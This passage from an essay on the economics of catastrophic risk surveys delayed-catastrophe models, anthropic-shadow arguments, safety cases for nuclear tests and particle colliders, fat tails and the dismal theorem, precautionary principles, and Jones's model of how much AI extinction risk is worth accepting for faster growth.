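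The rule assumes that the trials are independent and alike. A hundred trials without a disaster at one scale may be weak evidence that a trial ten times larger is safe.

### When a disaster may already be on its way

The danger often depends on how far a society goes, and nobody knows how far is too far. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a society that can raise or lower the level of some activity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which happens after a random delay. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes before the ice breaks and a skater who has turned back by then is closer to shore. In the model, however, the society gets no warning like the sound of a crack when it passes the threshold.

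The "legacy" of the past is the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way, given that none has happened yet. Suppose a society expands an activity twice. Each expansion has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold if nothing earlier has crossed it, and a catastrophe that is under way has a 5% chance of happening each year. The legacy then depends on the timing:

| When the society expanded | Legacy today |
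|---|---|
| Twice, ten years ago | 25% |
| Once ten years ago and once just now | 30% |
| Twice just now | 36% |

All three societies are at the same level and none has had a disaster, but harm from an older expansion has had more time to appear.

To find the best policy, Liski and Salanié work out two target levels. Q_E is where a society should stop expanding if it knows that it hasn't yet crossed the threshold. Q_D is the level to aim for if it knows that a catastrophe is coming. If Q_E is the lower of the two and the society starts below it, the society should expand until:

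G = λ / (λ + r) × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

- G is the gain from a slightly higher level, leaving the catastrophe aside.
- π is the legacy.
- h is the chance, per unit of extra activity, of crossing the threshold if the society has not crossed it already.
- D is the loss if the catastrophe happens at the current level, and D′ is how much that loss grows with each extra unit.
- λ is the yearly rate at which a catastrophe under way happens, and r is the discount rate. With λ at 5% and the discounting used earlier, the fraction is about one third, because the loss comes 20 years later on average.

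Setting π to 0 gives Q_E, and setting it to 1 gives Q_D.

When cutting back would do little to soften the catastrophe, Q_E is lower than Q_D, and a higher legacy is a reason for less caution. A third expansion with the same 20% chance of crossing the threshold would add 20 percentage points to the danger if the legacy were zero, but only 13 if it were 36%, because the earlier expansions may already have crossed the threshold. In a simulated pandemic, where the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system, a planner who cares mostly about production lets infections rise further after inheriting a fast outbreak than after a slow one.

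Q_D is lower than Q_E when the loss grows steeply with the level, because retreating early would then prevent much of the loss. Suppose that cutting back for a year gives up benefits of 1, and would reduce the loss by 70 if the catastrophe came that year. The expected reduction in the loss is 5% × 70 × π, where π is the legacy, so cutting back is worthwhile if the legacy is above 29%. The society that expanded twice ten years ago should carry on. The one that expanded once ten years ago and once just now should cut back for two years, and the one that expanded twice just now should cut back for seven. If nothing has happened by then, the legacy is low enough for the society to return to its old level. If that level was below Q_E, the society should eventually go beyond it. Experimentation can therefore stop and later resume, even though the society's values have not changed and its only new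 evidence is that nothing happened.

Earlier models left out this uncertainty about the past. In Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel's models from the 1990s, the catastrophe happens as soon as a society crosses the unknown threshold. The society therefore knows that every level it has already reached is safe, and has no reason to retreat as a precaution. This corresponds to a legacy of 0. In other models, common in climate economics, the catastrophe's hazard rate depends only on current conditions, so a society learns nothing from years without a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié interpret these models as assuming that the catastrophe is already under way, which corresponds to a legacy of 1.

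Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy might explain why Sweden had looser restrictions than Finland and Norway early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that nobody could contain the virus, which resembles a belief in a high legacy. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure what officials believed. In their model, they assume that the delay has the same average length however far a society overshoots the threshold, and that no warning signs appear before the catastrophe. Good monitoring would make the legacy less important.

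### A past that nobody could have observed

The calculations so far treat survival as ordinary evidence. Some researchers consider this a mistake for disasters that would have killed everyone, because nobody would have been left to record one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on historical frequencies systematically underestimate such risks.

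*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrated the idea with a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. There is then a 5% chance that an eruption happens and humanity survives, and a 50% chance that no eruption happens. Survivors therefore find an eruption in their past in only 1 case out of 11, and would seem to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) likewise argued that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years does not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years, because Earth might just have been extremely lucky.

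Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that these arguments overlook what survival itself shows. People who have survived should indeed expect to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But a long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and the two effects cancel out. For example, suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption. If eruptions have probability p in each period, the chance of this record is:

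11 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰ × 0.1

The 0.1 is the chance of surviving the eruption, and it doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every value of p. The record is 72 times more likely if p is 1 in 11 than if p is 1 in 2. The observed frequency is therefore the best estimate after all.

Thomas also imagines a Martian observer who would have survived humanity's destruction. The Martian can treat Earth's record as ordinary evidence, and a person on Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that this depends on a disputed view about what people can infer from their own existence. The argument is still convincing, because Bayes' rule depends on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and long survival is improbable if a hazard is deadly.

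If Thomas is right, the rule of three applies even to extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's long survival to estimate the natural risk of extinction. About 200,000 years without extinction implies that this risk is at most roughly 1 in 67,000 a year. The estimate covers only dangers that humanity's ancestors also faced, so it doesn't apply to new technologies.

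### Arguing that a first trial is safe

A technology that has never been used has no safety record, so the case for its safety has to come from theory, as it did before the first nuclear test. In a 1946 report, a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

A nuclear fire can spread only if the hot air produces energy faster than it loses it. The physicists most feared a reaction between nitrogen nuclei. As the nuclei heat up, they pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily, but still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with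 a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

They were less certain than this suggests. The margin of safety narrowed at very high temperatures, although no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures. The report ended with a call for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had written in 1945 that the first test carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, since the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Later work greatly strengthened the argument. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

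Particle accelerators raised a similar worry. Critics feared that collisions at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) or CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might destroy Earth by creating a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that the collisions might cause vacuum decay, in which space collapses into a lower-energy state that spreads at the speed of light.

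*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reviews the safety reports on particle accelerators. The main defence was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already cause similar collisions, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars are still there. This record is much longer than any experiment could provide, but the collisions are not quite the same. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed, while an accelerator's head-on collisions can leave slow debris that has more chance to react. A study for RHIC allowed for this by estimating how many strangelets cosmic rays create in free space and how many stars they would then have destroyed. It put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

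Tegmark and Bostrom thought that this kind of argument still ignored observer selection, and proposed an upper limit that avoids this bias. They argued that if cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred that there is at most about one sterilising catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that nature causes such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion.

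Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, found two errors in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument. First, if catastrophes happen at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its next few billion years as one that forms early, so most of these risks cannot be estimated from Earth's age. The inference works only for catastrophes like vacuum decay, which would also keep new planets from forming. Second, under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, nature causes such events only ten times as often as accelerators, not 1,000 times. If Thomas is right, the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom set out to correct also did not exist. So either the original safety argument or the published correction was mistaken, and RHIC had been running for five years before anyone raised the problem.

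For black holes at the LHC, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments in 2008, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside Earth, and Earth has survived.
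3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in print, but Mangano gave one of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that such a figure is much smaller than the chance that the estimate itself is wrong.

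The LHC has since run for more than a decade without harm, but ten such years on their own would only rule out a yearly risk above about 26%. Counting collisions instead of years doesn't lower that limit, because each further year adds a similar number of collisions. The case for safety therefore still depends on theory and on the survival of objects that cosmic rays have hit.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

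Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability people need is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The total would hardly change even if the report's figure were 1 in 10⁴⁰.

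An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 bomb knew the relevant theory, but a faulty model made their forecast wrong. A spacecraft was lost near Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Exaggerating known dangers, as the physicists did in 1946, doesn't protect against an error that nobody has thought of.

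Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments fail by using a study of biomedical papers, which implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received close scrutiny. The RHIC study relied on about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. These estimates are rough, since physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and many flawed papers reach a true conclusion.

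The most uncertain number is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no justification for assuming such a low figure without further argument. But they also had no evidence that it was higher, so the calculation shows a gap in the safety case, not that the collider was too dangerous to run.

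Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- A mistake could mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. But if that figure is close to zero, a mistake has far more room to raise the risk than to lower it.
- No argument can ever be certain. But a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each of two has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments provide some of this protection, though they share some of the same physics.
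- The reasoning might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil. But nobody knows of any way in which this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.
- Their own reasoning could be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that one should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

They also recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations, and that some experts try to prove the experiment dangerous while others defend it. These checks can reduce the chance of a mistake but cannot remove it. In the running example, a one-in-a-million risk of ruin would lower the value of the trial by only about 0.00001, so the risk matters only if the possible loss counts for far more than the payoffs in that calculation.

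## How much should very unlikely, very large losses count?

Suppose destruction in the running example counts as a loss of L years of the old technology's benefit, on top of the payoffs it would end. A trial with probability q of destruction is then worth 13.4 − q(12.6 + L), which is better than never trying if L is below 3.4/q − 12.6. This limit is 327 years of benefit at a risk of 1%, and about 3.4 million years at a risk of one in a million.

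If L is infinite, the society should refuse every trial that carries any risk. But if the old technology could also destroy the society, both options have an infinite expected loss, and comparing them this way cannot show which is better. Economists have debated whether infinite losses make sense, mainly in connection with climate change.

### Thin and fat tails

Tail risk is the risk of very unlikely but very large losses. How much it matters depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. In a thin-tailed distribution it falls at least exponentially, and in a fat-tailed one it falls more slowly. For example, two kinds of accident could each cause a loss above 1 half the time, but have different tails:

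thin: P(loss > x) = 2⁻ˣ

fat: P(loss > x) = (1 + 0.414x)⁻²

| Size of loss | Chance of a larger loss, thin tail | Chance of a larger loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 1,800 |

With the thin tail, the probability of losing more than a given amount halves with each extra unit. With the fat tail, doubling a large amount cuts that probability only to about a quarter. Losses above 10 units make up less than 1% of the average loss with the thin tail and 35% with the fat tail.

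A short record of accidents may not show whether a danger has a thin or a fat tail. Even with the fat tail, there is a 46% chance that 20 accidents include no loss above 10. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compared two distributions for global warming this century, both with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 0.7% with the thin tail and 4.1% with the fat one. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was right.

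### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that fat tails can overwhelm everything else in a cost–benefit analysis. The argument, which he called the "dismal theorem", concerns consumption about two centuries from now, relative to consumption today.

The argument begins with uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, a bell curve with thin tails. If people know the spread, an outcome five standard deviations below the average has a chance of 1 in 3.5 million. But if they have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, the true spread may be larger, and extreme outcomes would then be much more likely. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution called Student's t, whose tails matter less as evidence accumulates but stay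 fat with any finite amount. If the estimate rests on ten observations, the chance of an outcome that far below the average rises to about 1 in 3,700. With 100 observations, it is about 1 in 800,000.

Marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, rises as consumption falls. If relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one living on a hundredth. In the usual formula, C⁻ᵞ, marginal utility grows without limit as consumption, C, approaches zero.

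Weitzman then combined the two. Let M be the amount of consumption a society should give up today for one more certain unit in the future:

M = β × E[C⁻ᵞ] = β × ∫ e⁻ᵞʸ f(y) dy

Here β is the discount factor and f(y) is the probability density of y. When γ is 2, each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the value of an extra unit by 100. With a fat tail, each further tenfold fall reduces the density by a smaller factor than the one before, and eventually by much less than 100. The product of that value and the density then keeps growing as consumption falls, so M is infinite. If people knew the spread, M would be finite.

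Taken literally, this means giving up almost everything today to protect the future. Weitzman did not recommend that, and avoided the infinity by setting a floor on the consumption that the calculation counts. The floor depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If they value civilisation at 100 times a person's consumption, roughly the usual figure for a single life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption when γ is 2. If they value it ten times as highly, the floor is 0.1%. The exact theorem is that M grows without limit as this value rises. A cost–benefit analysis may therefore depend mainly on the value people place on civilisation, which nobody knows.

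The problem arises only if the possible loss is very large compared with everything a society has. A faulty battery can do only limited damage, so Weitzman's argument is less relevant to it than to a technology whose harm could spread worldwide.

### Objections to an infinite loss

Placing an infinite value on survival leads to choices that nobody would accept. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that a society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility function, the society should pay even if the probability of a collision is 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as people place a finite value on reducing their own risk of death.

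A fat tail also isn't enough to produce an infinite loss. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to cᵏ, and expected marginal utility is finite if γ is below k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from large falls in output, mainly in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values between about 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, γ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than most economists assume. But these were wars and economic collapses in individual countries, and the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a technology that could harm every country at once.

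Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. If a society can do nothing to prevent the worst outcomes, their size should not affect its choices.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) discusses a related objection. If a society could set aside a reserve that was certain to survive, consumption could not fall to zero, and adding to the reserve would have only finite value. The society should then save something but not everything. Millner replies that nobody can guarantee such a reserve would survive a climate catastrophe.

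Millner thinks the objections to fat tails have similar answers. For instance, physics may limit how much the planet can warm by a given date, but warming could still eventually reach a level at which consumption falls to zero. If γ is at least 1, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite.

The objection to the utility function is stronger. If utility has a lower limit, sufficiently unlikely outcomes no longer affect which of two policies is better. How unlikely they must be depends on the limit, so a one-in-a-million risk can still be decisive if the loss is large enough. Millner adds that society's total loss can be unlimited even if each person's is limited, because a few people may be extremely averse to risk. Whether to count their preferences in this way is an ethical question that expected utility theory does not settle.

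### What remains once the loss has a limit

Pindyck calculated the effect of putting a cap on marginal utility. In this model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, and γ is 2. With the two warming distributions described above, Pindyck's formulas give these expected values for an extra unit of future consumption, compared with a unit today:

| Level of consumption below which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
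|---|---|---|
| 20% of today's | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

If the cap applies at 10% of today's consumption, the thin-tailed distribution gives slightly more reason to act, because it makes moderate warming more likely. At Weitzman's floor of 1%, the fat tail makes future consumption almost five times as valuable as the thin tail does, and lowering the floor to 0.1% raises that value nearly fivefold again. The cap therefore keeps the value finite but doesn't determine how much a society should spend. Pindyck concludes that a society needs to consider the whole range of outcomes, and that a significant chance of a preventable catastrophe can justify strong action whether the tail is fat or thin.

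### Several catastrophes at once

A society also has to pay for protection against other dangers. Pindyck imagines a society facing twelve possible catastrophes. It would pay 10% of its output to avert any one of them if that were the only threat, but it cannot spend 120% of its output to avert all twelve.

In 2015 Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck developed this into a general model, which showed that averting every catastrophe that passes its own cost–benefit test can be a mistake. Suppose there are five similar dangers and γ is 2. Averting any one of them would permanently cost 15% of consumption. Considered alone, each is worth averting at a cost of up to 20%, so each passes its own test. In this model the benefits add up while the costs multiply, so averting n of them is worth as much as multiplying consumption permanently by:

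(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85ⁿ

| Number averted | Equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3% |
| 2 | +8.4% |
| 3 | +7.5% |
| 4 | +4.4% |
| 5 | −0.2% |

The society should avert two of the five, and averting all of them is slightly worse than averting none. Each project leaves the society with less to spend, so giving up another 15% for the next one hurts more. If each project costs only a tiny share of consumption, this effect nearly disappears, and judging projects one at a time does little harm.

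### The precautionary principle

Some people reject this kind of weighing for the gravest dangers and favour a precautionary principle, a name that covers several different rules. These rules differ from the earlier argument about irreversible steps, which favoured waiting because the society would learn something in the meantime. A common objection to all of them is that doing nothing may also lead to catastrophe.

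The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is compatible with ordinary decision theory, which doesn't require certainty. The objection has little force against this form, because the rule applies equally to dangers from keeping an old technology. But the rule gives no way to choose between two dangerous options.

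Maximin is a stricter rule that selects the option with the best worst case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid every option, including inaction, but he defended maximin for some catastrophes, when regulators cannot assign probabilities and avoiding the worst case does not mean giving up too much. Without these limits, maximin would reject even the harmless trial in the running example.

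Maximin stops being useful if inaction can also end in extinction. Suppose that keeping the old technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction and adopting the new one has a one-in-a-million chance. Their worst cases are equally bad, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Sunstein's version would not apply here, because the probabilities are known. But if regulators knew only that one option was much more dangerous than the other, maximin would still give them no reason to prefer the safer one.

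In 2014 Nassim Taleb and four co-authors proposed a precautionary principle for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. They argued that no benefit justifies taking such risks repeatedly, because even small ones add up, as in the earlier example of twenty trials. Anyone who wants to introduce a technology that may carry such a risk would have to show that it is safe. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power stations, whose accidents they considered local.

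The mathematics is sound for independent risks that do not shrink. It is harder to decide which harms could spread without limit, and most of the dispute over modified crops is about that question. The rule also works badly when either choice could lead to ruin. Suppose an old technology has a 0.1% risk of ruin each year, and switching to a new one would end that risk but carry a one-time risk of 1%. Keeping the old technology for a century carries a 9.5% risk, so a society that refuses to switch is more likely to be ruined. It could instead minimise the total probability of ruin, but it would then need to estimate the probabilities for both options.

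### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A new technology might also have consequences that nobody has foreseen. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that this can justify precaution when people understand one option well and the other depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is.

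*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) proposes a way to include such surprises. Standard decision theory requires a complete list of possible situations. Dominitz and Manski add an unnamed "residual state" and give every situation a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1. Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but the decision-maker sets limits on how much better one option could be than another in that state.

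In the running example, trying the new technology is 10 better than never trying it if the technology is good, and 1 worse if it is bad. Suppose these two situations have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the residual state has a weight of 0.1. In the residual state, the old technology is better by between 5 and 100. The two known situations contribute 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 in favour of trying, and the residual state contributes between 0.5 and 10 against it. The total could therefore be positive or negative, so it does not settle whether to try the new technology.

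Dominitz and Manski also consider minimax regret, a rule that minimises how far a choice could fall short of the best available one. The greatest weighted regret is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from trying the new technology and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from never trying it, so the society should keep the old technology. If an unpleasant surprise could cost at most 30, the greatest regret from trying would be 3, and the society should try. If the surprise could instead make either technology better by as much as 100, the greatest regret would be 10 for both, and the rule would no longer favour precaution.

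Such weights do not work with maximin. If every payoff is positive, multiplying one by zero makes it the lowest, so a situation the decision-maker considers impossible becomes the worst case.

This method makes the argument for precaution explicit but does not supply the numbers. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that people may find it hard to weight the residual state, and they plan to study whether decision-makers find the idea useful.

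### How much prevention ordinary analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on prevention without assuming infinite losses or adopting a special rule for catastrophes. They consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put the risk at 17% or more over a century, which is about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

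Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes monitoring for new pathogens, developing vaccines, reducing nuclear risks and funding AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Its value is then:

- **Lives saved:** at least 181,500 American lives on average, since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a population of 330 million.
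- **Value today:** $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. This is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.
- **Value after discounting:** $646 billion, if the whole benefit arrives ten years later and the discount rate is 7% a year.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that reduction and less cautious values for lives and discounting, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The programme would also cost well under 1% of American output, so paying for several projects at once would hardly be a problem.

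The reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. The case for preventing pandemics is firmer because it doesn't depend on unprecedented disasters. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. On that estimate, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures are likely to cost.

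These calculations give almost no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley argue that treating their absence as an overwhelming loss would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, as would placing infinite value on survival. They argue that voters would not accept such sacrifices, and they expect a policy based on ordinary cost–benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss.

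## How much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth?

In the running example, a society would accept an 86% risk of destruction for a technology that might yield 10 a year instead of 2. That calculation treats ten times the benefit as ten times as good, however much people already have. But an extra dollar matters less to people as they grow richer, and they have more to lose by dying. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built both facts into a model of advanced AI that could make everyone much richer or kill them all.

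In the model, running the AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries the same small risk of human extinction. A planner acting for everyone chooses how many years to run it. If people survive, they permanently keep the level of consumption they have reached.

### When to switch it off

Let c be consumption per person, u(c) the utility of a year of life at that level, with death counting as zero, and u′(c) marginal utility. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, running the AI for another year adds gc to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c). It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

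δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), so v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should therefore run the AI until v(c) equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because the gain and the loss both affect everyone in every later year.

Jones starts from a v of about 6, based on the values American policymakers use. They typically value a life at around $10 million. A 40-year-old may have another 40 years to live, so each year is worth $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000.

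At a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, γ. Setting today's consumption at 1 and today's v at 6 gives:

| γ | Utility of a year, u(c) | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
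| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If γ is 1, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 6.7, so people have to become enormously rich before they would rather keep what they have than risk extinction for faster growth. If γ is 2, doubling consumption raises that value from 6 to 13, so they should stop taking the risk at a much lower level of consumption.

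At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. At 10% growth, the limit is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that limit.

The growth rate matters just as much. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the AI is worth running only if it brings growth of more than 6%. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the dangers could come before the large gains, which may take a long time because tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest of the economy. Society would then face years of risk with little growth in return.

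Making the AI safer can increase the total risk in this model. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5% and γ is 1, the planner should run the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises to 50%. If γ is 2, the planner should run it for 11 years, and the total risk rises slightly, to 5.3%.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

If γ is 2, the utility of a year of life is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only one sixth better. Someone choosing between today's consumption forever and a gamble on infinite consumption should refuse the gamble if its risk of death is above 1 in 7, or about 14%.

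Jones's richer model lowers this limit, because people would keep getting richer without AI. The planner now decides whether to adopt the AI permanently, and the whole risk comes at once when it launches. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. These are the highest risks that the planner should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
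|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it resembles the problem with infinite losses, because an infinite value again outweighs all finite ones. The problem does not arise if γ is above 1.

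Jones published a revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and summarised its results in slides called *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). The highest acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth is 33% if γ is 1, much as before. If γ is 2 or 3, it is 2% or less, compared with 4.9% for γ = 2 in the working paper. If AI halves the death rate, a planner with a γ of 3 should still accept a risk of about 25%.

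### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The extra 100 years are as good as the first 100, whereas extra income adds little for people who are already rich. If γ is 2, longer lives raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Faster growth accounts for very little of the 29%, since Jones's formula gives 26% even if AI halves the death rate without speeding up growth.

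An individual may not care whether they die of cancer or because of AI, in which case only their total risk of dying matters. But the calculation also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would justify a lower limit on acceptable risk.

The acceptable risk also depends on how medicine would progress without AI. Jones assumes that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If ordinary research would halve it in 50 years, the 29% limit falls to about 20%.

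Valuing the distant future more highly can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones lowered the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points and recalculated the limits for infinite consumption with γ at 2. If AI does not lengthen lives, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring later generations close to maximum utility anyway, so AI adds little to their utility, while extinction would eliminate all of it. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%.

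That 91% depends heavily on how the planner counts people. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year and ignores discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%. Someone who cares about how well people live, but not about how many there are, has much less reason to accept such a risk.

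### Testing the other assumptions

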